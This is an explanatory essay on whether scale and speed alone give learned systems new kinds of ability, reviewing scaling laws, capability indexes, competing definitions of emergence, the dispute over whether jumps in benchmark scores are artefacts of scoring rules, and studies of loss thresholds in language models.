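# Do speed and scale alone produce new kinds of ability in learned systems?

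## What would count as a new ability

People who study minds and machines disagree about whether making a system bigger or faster gives it new kinds of ability or only lets it do more of what it already does, or do it sooner. The disagreement matters in practice for artificial intelligence, where developers have for years improved language models (programs that learn to predict and write text) partly by making them larger.

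Suppose a language model adds three-digit numbers badly, and its developers build another that is thirty times the size, changing nothing else about how they make it. The new model adds well, but the smaller one also got a few sums right, so this seems less like a new kind of ability than an improvement in an old one. Now suppose a scientist's brain starts to run a thousand times faster, so that a year of thinking takes under nine hours. She has the same ideas she would have had anyway, but someone who needed her answer by tomorrow would see the change as more than a difference of degree.

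### What can grow

A learned system gets its skills from experience rather than from written rules. Brains and neural networks are both learned systems. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how developers make a language model. They start with random parameters and a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters to make the real text more likely. Repeating this over a huge body of text is called pretraining. Post-training follows, and now consists mainly of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can score.

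Four quantities can grow: scale, serial steps, parallel copies, and wall-clock speed. Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Increasing scale produces a different system, with different parameters. Serial steps are computing steps that must run in order because each needs the previous result, as in long division. Parallel copies run at the same time without waiting for each other. Wall-clock speed is only the rate at which the steps run.

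A program that finishes in a second instead of an hour prints the same output, so speed can matter only through something outside the computation, such as a deadline, a rival, or a lifespan. This is easy to miss because a program that runs a thousand times faster for a fixed year also completes a thousand times as many serial steps, and the extra steps can change the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a mind that is merely faster, which he calls a "speed superintelligence", from one that is smarter in kind, which he calls a "quality superintelligence".

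### Loss, scaling laws and capability indexes

Much of the dispute turns on what people choose to measure. The most basic measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, averaged per token. Greene writes it as average surprise:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per token. At one quarter the loss is 2 bits, so lower is better. The loss, also called "log-perplexity", is the number of bits per token to which the model could compress the text, so Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring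 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A model's abilities can therefore improve considerably while its pretraining loss stays the same.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a smooth function of parameters, data or compute. The simplest one, for parameters, has the form

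L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of trained models. Take α = 0.08 for illustration. Doubling N then lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying N by ten lowers it by about 17%. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, quotes the 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported power laws of this kind for parameters, data and compute alike. The trends ran over more than six orders of magnitude, provided that neither of the other two factors was the bottleneck, and that paper adds that the curve must flatten somewhere before the loss reaches zero. The formula has no kink in it. But it describes an average over all text, which reveals little about any one skill, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise what happens without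 supplying a complete causal mechanism.

Users care more about what a model can do, and for that researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The trouble with benchmarks is that they wear out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that models max out most of them within years or even months, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The result is a capability index, one number that stands for many scores. The research group Epoch AI maintains a version of it, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rests on this curve:

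expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope that varies by benchmark. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values, and a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very good in its own field. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity and found that it predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data.

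### What "alone" requires

Crediting a new ability to scale alone requires holding the method fixed while only scale grows. This has rarely happened in the history of language models. Epoch AI finds that the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This is a new method and also adds serial steps, so the faster rise is poor evidence about the effect of size.

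Loss curves plotted against time have the same weakness. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on one fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But the horizontal axis shows release dates, not compute, so the plot can't show whether the change came from more hardware, a newer design, better data or some combination of them.

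A fair test of scale keeps the training recipe fixed but lets parameters, data and compute grow together, because a huge network trained on too little data would test the effect of the data shortage. A fair test of speed gives a faster version of the same mind the same starting knowledge and lets it learn more by the means it already had. Running a thousand copies that never communicate only adds scale, but a scheme for dividing up their work and merging their answers also adds a method, and how much of the result to attribute to that scheme is a matter of judgement.

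### Four meanings of "new"

Even with the method fixed, people use "qualitatively new" in at least four senses, and an ability can be new in one sense without being new in the others.

People who call an ability new may mean that performance rises sharply, over a range of scale that is narrow compared with the whole range tested. How sharp the rise is depends partly on the test. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML. When a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, although the gain in ability is the same. Anyone who had fitted the slope for ARC-AGI from earlier models would expect the larger rise. A sharp change can therefore be predictable, and it need not involve anything new inside the model.

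An unpredicted change is a rise in performance that nobody could have forecast from smaller systems with the methods of the time. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts a standard example, in which models were tested on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Fitted to the first two results, a straight line against the logarithm of size would have predicted about 32% for the largest model, while an S-shaped curve of the kind behind the capability index would have predicted about 99%. A forecaster with only those two results could not have known which curve to trust. It is also hard to tell whether the rise was sharp, because most of it happened somewhere between the second and third models, which differ thirteenfold in size. Predictability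 depends on the forecasting method as well as the model, so a better method could mean that an ability no longer counts as new in this sense, even if the ability itself hasn't changed.

A new mechanism is an internal procedure that the smaller or earlier system did not use. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found inside it what looked like a representation of the board. If this was a new mechanism, it arose through training, since the network's size did not change. Krakauer and colleagues doubt this example because another study interpreted the apparent board as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it to predict moves.

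The most demanding meaning is an out-of-reach ability, one that the smaller or slower system would lack however much time or however many attempts it had. The physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) gives a clear illustration from molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Through a quantum effect, the nitrogen slips through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody observes it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it can keep its left- or right-handedness, while ammonia cannot keep its orientation however long anyone waits. The same physical laws hold for all these molecules,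 and the flipping slows down by degrees, so a difference that no amount of time makes up can arise without a sudden threshold or a new law.

Three-digit addition probably fails this last test. The 13-billion-parameter model already got some sums right, and it might have got many more right given repeated tries and a way to check its answers. The fast scientist also fails the test if a slower version of her would live long enough to finish the work and nothing would spoil in the meantime.

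### Emergence, and the quarrel over the word

Anderson's essay is the usual starting point for the claim that quantity turns into quality. Anderson argued against the belief, common among particle physicists, that once the fundamental laws are known, the fundamental work is done. He accepted that ordinary matter obeys those laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. Large aggregates of particles behave in ways that are not a simple extrapolation from a few particles, and each level of complexity needs its own concepts. His main example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, which went unexplained for 30 years after physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it.

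People who cite Anderson's essay often omit two details. First, transitions are perfectly sharp only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles, which real systems only approach. Ten particles whirling around each other have no definite shape, but a nucleus with many more has one to a good approximation. Second, Anderson allowed that the simplest physical cases may have no useful parallel with complex biological or cultural ones, so the essay is weak support for any particular claim about neural networks. The essay ends with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, followed by a conversation in 1920s Paris in which Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that they have more money.

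In work on language models, the meaning of "emergence" has drifted. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and many later papers use the word for any jump in scores. Krakauer and colleagues object that this amounts to a name for surprise. They argue that in the sciences that study complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new and coarser description of it works. Emergence in this sense does not require a jump. In fluid dynamics, their main example, a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass are enough to predict how water moves through a pipe, without the position of every molecule.

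Their minimum requirement follows from this. There must be a coarse-graining, meaning a small set of variables that stands in for a great many details, and the shorter description must still predict what the system does. Beyond that they expect at least some of five conditions to hold:

- Scaling: adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation, which permits a simpler description.
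- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that arose from one task serve for different ones.

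A jump in scores satisfies none of these by itself. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once the programmer adds its last control loop. Performance leaps at that point, but nothing has emerged. They also see a difficulty with systems that learn. The electrical properties of quartz come from atoms that nobody trained, whereas a language model takes in an enormous amount of structure from human text, and an ability that training has in effect programmed into it is a weak candidate for emergence. As a more persuasive case, they cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-type network. A peak in the error curve coincides with an identifiable reorganisation of the network, a qualitative change in the statistics of its weights.

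Other writers share the complaint but draw different conclusions. Havlík imagines a world in which people had built only large models. Without small models to compare them with, people could not apply Wei's definition, yet the abilities would still exist and have causes. Havlík nevertheless considers those abilities genuinely emergent, because no one can derive them from the activity of single neurons. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie also observes that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for emergence.

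These broader definitions don't help much in comparing a small system with a large one. No single artificial neuron can add, so even the model that got 1% of its sums right had an emergent property in McKenzie's sense. The stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues at least gives researchers something to look for. It is closest to the third meaning of "new", a new mechanism, and it is laborious to apply, because test scores can't show whether a system meets it and researchers have to examine the inside of the network. It is also of little use for questions about speed. The scientist who thinks a thousand times faster has the same concepts and internal organisation as before, so her speed alone would meet none of the five conditions, even if she finished work that her slower self would have died before completing.

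## Jumps in test scores and the scoring rules that create them

The dispute over emergence in language models began with test scores. In 2022 a group of 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for language models, called the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench. On most tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, scores rose smoothly as the models grew. On others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. The BIG-bench researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour and devised a measure of it. The main objection to these jumps dates from the same work. As Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the BIG-bench researchers also noticed that the jumps disappeared under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

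### The record of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered cases of this kind from several model families. It counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Most of its evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which a model reads a few solved examples and then a new question, with no change to its parameters.

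| Test | Model family | Next smaller model, near chance | First model well above chance | Training compute of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
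| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 came from OpenAI, and the other four families came from Google and its sister company DeepMind. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, on which random guessing scores 25%. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The gaps in training compute between models are very wide. Wei and colleagues list four sizes of Gopher, and the whole rise on MMLU took place between the two largest, which differ 43-fold in training compute. On a logarithmic axis, that gap covers more than half the distance from the smallest of the four to the largest. The rise was sharp in the sense of the previous section if it happened within a tenth of the gap, but hardly so if it was spread across all of it. Nobody trained the models in between,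 so we can't tell how sharp it was.

Of these cases, Word in Context best supports the view that scale alone produces new abilities. GPT-3 failed the test at its largest size, and its developers suspected this was because the model reads text only from left to right. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion, with both sizes trained on the same amount of text.

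Comparisons between model families are less useful. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, though both used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design explain this. A threshold such as "13 billion parameters" therefore depends on how a model is built and trained as well as on the task. Wei and colleagues also sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand to see which kinds showed jumps, and found no clear pattern. Jumps were fairly uncommon among arithmetic and mathematics tasks, even though the most famous examples come from them.

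Some prompting methods also worked only at large scale. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei writes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that small models do worse this way than when they answer directly, because they cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning and their own steps mislead them. On school mathematics problems, the method began to help LaMDA at about 10²³ operations of training compute. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports a 57% success rate on GSM8K, a set of such problems, for models trained with 10²⁴ operations.

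A method can harm one model and help a larger one without any jump in ability, though this reversal seems more like a difference in kind than a rising score does. If accuracy with written steps starts lower than accuracy without them but climbs faster, the two smooth curves cross, and the crossing point looks like a threshold. Some of these thresholds also shift. Fine-tuning on written instructions lowered scores for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at 68 billion. Another team later made it work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

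### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Their main example is exact match, the rule under which an answer scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

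exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| p | Answers with all ten tokens right | Average number of right tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.9 |

When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model's exact-match score barely changes. An equal gain from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 points, and the much smaller gain from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 55. The last column follows p. Schaeffer and colleagues use a roughly linear score of this kind, called token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. If the only errors are wrong tokens, the average distance is L(1 − p), which falls from 5 to 1 to 0.1 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99.

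A scaling law links p to the size of the model. With the loss measured in bits, as in the previous section, p is 2^(−loss). If the loss on the answer's tokens follows a power law in the number of parameters N, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ 2^(−L · (N₀/N)^α)

Nothing in this formula is abrupt, yet its graph can lie along the floor for most of the tested range and then climb.

Multiple-choice scoring does the same thing more crudely. The model earns the point if the right option has the highest probability, so with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. Small test sets add to the problem by hiding low success rates. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and readers of the graph will conclude that it can't do the task at all.

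Schaeffer and colleagues readily admit that the derivation is rough, describing one step as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". It treats tokens as independent, for example, though they are not. A bigger difficulty is the steepness the formula implies. Because L only multiplies the power law, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. The steepness depends on α, which measures how fast the loss falls on that particular task. With the α of 0.08 used earlier for text in general, raising exact match from 10% to 90% would require a model more than ten quadrillion times as large.

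GPT-3's addition scores rose far faster than that. If the formula holds, the rise from 1% to 8% between 6 and 13 billion parameters means each doubling in size cut the loss on those sums by about 42%, compared with 5% for text in general. Exact-match scores showed little of this improvement while p was low, but the speed of the improvement must come from the model.

Putting the same two scores into the formula gives a forecast of about 72% for the model with 175 billion parameters, which scored 80%. This is much closer than the previous section's forecasts of 32% from the straight line and 99% from the S-shaped curve. But the forecast was made after the result was known, and it is sensitive to rounding. If the 1% score was really 0.5%, the forecast becomes 81%, and if it was really 1.5%, the forecast becomes 63%. Still, the result suggests that the most quoted jump was less mysterious than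 it looked.

### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic. They tested the four publicly available GPT-3 models, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump when answers had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, scores improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test items and found that every model, even the smallest, was above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L.

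Berti and colleagues are unconvinced, partly because they find the supposedly smooth curves irregular. They also point out that the graph with the extra test items has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. And they doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, its answer is only one token away from correct but off by 7,000. Miranda offers a reply of sorts in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), arguing that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, and that nobody concludes the pupil can't do mathematics.

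Edit distance may well be a poor measure of arithmetic, but it is good enough to detect whether small models were improving, which is all this test requires. The gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters is a more serious weakness, since four data points with a 26-fold jump between the last two can't establish that improvement is smooth. The most convincing result is that accuracy falls geometrically with answer length, because p^L predicted this and it holds under exact match, without switching to a more lenient metric.

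The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. For each combination of task, scoring rule and model family, the researchers divided the range of the scores by the typical step from one model to the next, so that one big leap among small steps gives a high number. Of the 39 scoring rules that BIG-bench prefers, at most 5 produced any possible jump. In Wei's hand-compiled catalogue, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, more than 92% of the BIG-bench jumps appeared under just two rules, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the researchers rescored some of its multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

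The 92% would mean less if those two rules scored most of the tasks anyway, and the figure comes without that comparison. Berti and colleagues also consider the cutoff for a jump, a value of 100, far too strict. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, although most people would see a leap. The switch to the Brier score also covered just three tasks in one family. On the other hand, Schaeffer and colleagues raise a problem that the catalogue's defenders have not really answered. Some 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make around 88,000 combinations, and anyone who searches that many graphs will find a few jumps by luck.

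In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters or digits showed similar jumps when they had to get several answers in a row right to earn a point. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump when the underlying improvement is gradual. We can only tell whether one did so for a particular jump in a language model by examining that model's outputs.

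The paper says that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, but it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of human-level AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that claim, because in all three the researchers explained or produced jumps in existing models and never forecast the score of a model that had not yet been built.

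### Wei's replies

Wei accepts that some jumps flatten under gentler scoring but doubts that this matters much. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and no use to the person asking. This is a good argument about usefulness, because a program that fails to run or a transfer to the wrong bank account is useless however few characters are wrong. A change from 0.1% to 90% therefore matters to whoever depends on the result. But we can infer little from it about what happened in the model, since gradual progress can produce the same change in p^L.

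The 2022 study by Wei and colleagues provides stronger evidence against Schaeffer's account. It plotted the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. For all six, the loss was already improving while the ordinary scores were still at chance, as Schaeffer's account predicts. But in the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent where the score jumped. The bend was large in one of them, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. In another, a modified form of arithmetic, the loss curve was only slightly smoother than the score curve.

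The study also reported that jumps remained under several rules with partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the sequences of words that an answer shares with a reference text. That finding is weaker than it appears, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and a variant of ROUGE change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. BLEU multiplies together its results for short and long sequences, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The bends in the loss are better evidence because they do not have this defect.

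Wei cites tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Exact-match scoring can't turn steady progress into such a dip, because p^L always rises when p rises. If the score falls, the model must have got worse at the task in some way.

Wei's remaining reply is that a smooth substitute score would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict when exact match would rise, but when Wei wrote, nobody had shown that they could. The loss curves of 2022 had not made such predictions possible. Wei noted that some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper did not explain how to tell which scores would jump, or when. Researchers have since made some progress. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), for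 instance, reports forecasts from models with up to 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU, but only 1.9 times less on a test of common sense.

### What remains of "new"

The objection mostly weakens the claim that abilities appear sharply. When a test scores long answers by exact match or uses multiple-choice questions, a steep graph is no evidence that the model itself changed steeply. But the argument assumes that p, the probability of getting a token right, improves smoothly, and sometimes it doesn't. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of a single correct token as small language models trained. With only one token (L = 1), exact match has no probabilities to multiply together, yet the probability stayed tiny for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved version of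 the model and the next. These jumps happened during training rather than between model sizes, though larger models made them earlier on average and more reliably.

Chance also affects whether scores appear to jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. The runs at a given size differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size, as was done for the 2022 record, can therefore get a steep or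 a gentle curve by chance.

The two groups of runs stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The scoring rule therefore didn't create the split, and individual runs do either learn to handle longer sums or fail to. Highly successful runs first appeared at a depth of three layers, but most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a curve drawn from single runs would usually put the minimum size too high.

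Even if the objection is right, the forecasters of 2020 did not predict the jumps. But the objection changes the explanation for their failure. They extrapolated exact-match scores near zero, which contain almost no information, when they could have extrapolated the loss on the answers. This would have worked for some tasks and failed for those where the loss curve itself bends.

The objection doesn't settle whether a network has developed a new mechanism. A network might replace one way of adding with a better one while p rose smoothly, or it might keep the old way and still jump in score when it crossed a scoring threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and treats it as an open question which jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

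A model that is right once in a thousand attempts can, in a sense, do a task that seems out of its reach, if someone can check its answers and let it try enough times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let models keep answering until they passed, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the rate rose steadily with size. Using only smaller models, the researchers predicted the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a programming test to within 0.05% before they trained it.

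Sampling also avoids a weakness in p^L, which gives the probability of only one text. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so that probability is a poor guide to the chance of success. On several tasks, Hu and colleagues found that the improvement in success rates accelerated with model size more than the usual formula allows, and they ruled out one explanation based on the number of reasoning steps. The curves were still smooth and the success rates still above zero.

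For short answers, then, many "absent" abilities were merely rare. This changes quickly as answers get longer. With p at 0.5, a ten-token answer is right about once in a thousand attempts, but a hundred-token answer is right about once in 10³⁰, and no computer will ever make that many attempts. A model with p at 0.99 gets the same hundred tokens right 37% of the time, although there is no threshold between the two and the probability never reaches zero. As with Anderson's molecules, a difference of degree becomes too large to make up by waiting. The same arithmetic applies to errors that accumulate over a long task.

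### Whether the abilities are only in-context learning

A separate objection concerns few-shot prompts rather than scoring. Lu and colleagues, a team led by Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt, suspected that the solved examples in these prompts affected the results. A model that does well after reading them may be showing in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, rather than, say, an understanding of social situations. As Berti and colleagues describe the study, the team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities, with two exceptions.

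One exception, Hindu Knowledge, depends on memorised facts. The other, Nonsense Word Grammar, tests grammar, and Wei and colleagues had already classed it among the tasks that improve smoothly. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic proficiency explain everything the models did. On this basis, the University of Bath predicted in a statement about the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), that larger models would write and follow instructions better but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

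The experiment does show that performance depended heavily on the examples, but it is less clear what the examples contributed. On MMLU, a model needs both the knowledge and the ability to reply in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on that test to the format. A model that fails without examples may lack the skill, or it may not have identified the kind of reply required. If the examples mainly supply the format, removing them hides a skill the model has.

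Lu and colleagues may have reduced a long list of emergent abilities to one, in-context learning, which is itself missing from small models and present in large ones. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) describes it as arising simply from scaling models and computation, without specialised training, and proposes that models recombine patterns of composition already present in ordinary text. Learning a new task from a handful of examples is a more general ability than adding or transliterating, so this reduction gives little support to the view that scale only improves existing abilities.

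Later scores refute the forecast that language models would not reason their way through hard problems. Berti and colleagues cite 96.4% on GSM8K for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the best result in the 2022 record was 57%, and 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions for OpenAI's o3. These scores are weaker evidence about scale, because o3 is a reasoning model, trained by a newer method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came before the reasoning models, and its training was closer to the older method, but Anthropic has not published its size or training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 57% came from either.

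## Thresholds in training loss and attempts to predict them

Developers can forecast a larger model's pretraining loss fairly well. If test scores depended predictably on loss, they could use the same forecast to predict abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for such a link in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained their own models and plotted test scores against loss instead of model size.

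### Scores against loss

The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text. All had the same network design and the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The three longest runs trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers saved and tested a copy about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on at most 500 billion tokens each. The tests were 12 datasets covering six kinds of task in both languages, from picking the likely next event in a story to school mathematics.

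On each dataset, models with equal losses generally scored about the same, even when one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was large and trained on little. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores in all three long runs stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The 28 models with less training stayed close to chance on all four.

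Du and colleagues measure loss with natural logarithms, so 2.2 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 11% (a geometric average). They propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A threshold in size then follows from the scaling law. For a fixed amount of training text, they write

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

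where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network became. If an ability appears at a loss of η, the network needs at least

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. With α at 0.3, an ability whose threshold lies half as far above the floor needs a network about ten times as large. If η lies below L∞, no size is enough.

So a smooth law can produce a definite minimum size, but that minimum depends on everything else that affects loss. This helps explain why thresholds in parameter count carry over so poorly from one model family to another. Du and colleagues mention LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute because its developers used more text and filtered it better. On this evidence, size is just one way of lowering the loss, and training on more text is another.

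The common curve also held for Meta's LLaMA models. Du and colleagues read the losses and scores of four model sizes off published graphs, and nearly all the points lay on one trend. The exceptions came from early in the training of the largest model. But this check used only question-answering and commonsense tasks, the kind that had shown no threshold in their own models, so it did not test the kink at a loss of 2.2.

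### What the kink adds to the dispute over metrics

MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice tests, so the flat stretch might have come from a scoring rule that counts only the top-ranked option. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the saved copies by the probability each gave to the right option. That probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose.

Du and colleagues also measured the Brier score, which improved even before the loss reached the threshold. For a question with four options, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that also knows nothing but puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. As it learns to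 spread its probabilities evenly, its score improves from 1.02 to 0.75, although it still can't tell which answer is right. Du and colleagues' models scored no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold.

This weakens one of the replies to the 2022 record. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had made some of LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, but that score can improve smoothly when a model merely becomes less overconfident. All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the thresholds on the two exam tests. But Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so p^L may still explain some of the flat stretch there.

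The answer format, which Zhao and colleagues blame for the jumps on MMLU, is a less likely cause here. Scores on the reading test RACE, which uses a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that some tasks have a threshold because they are harder.

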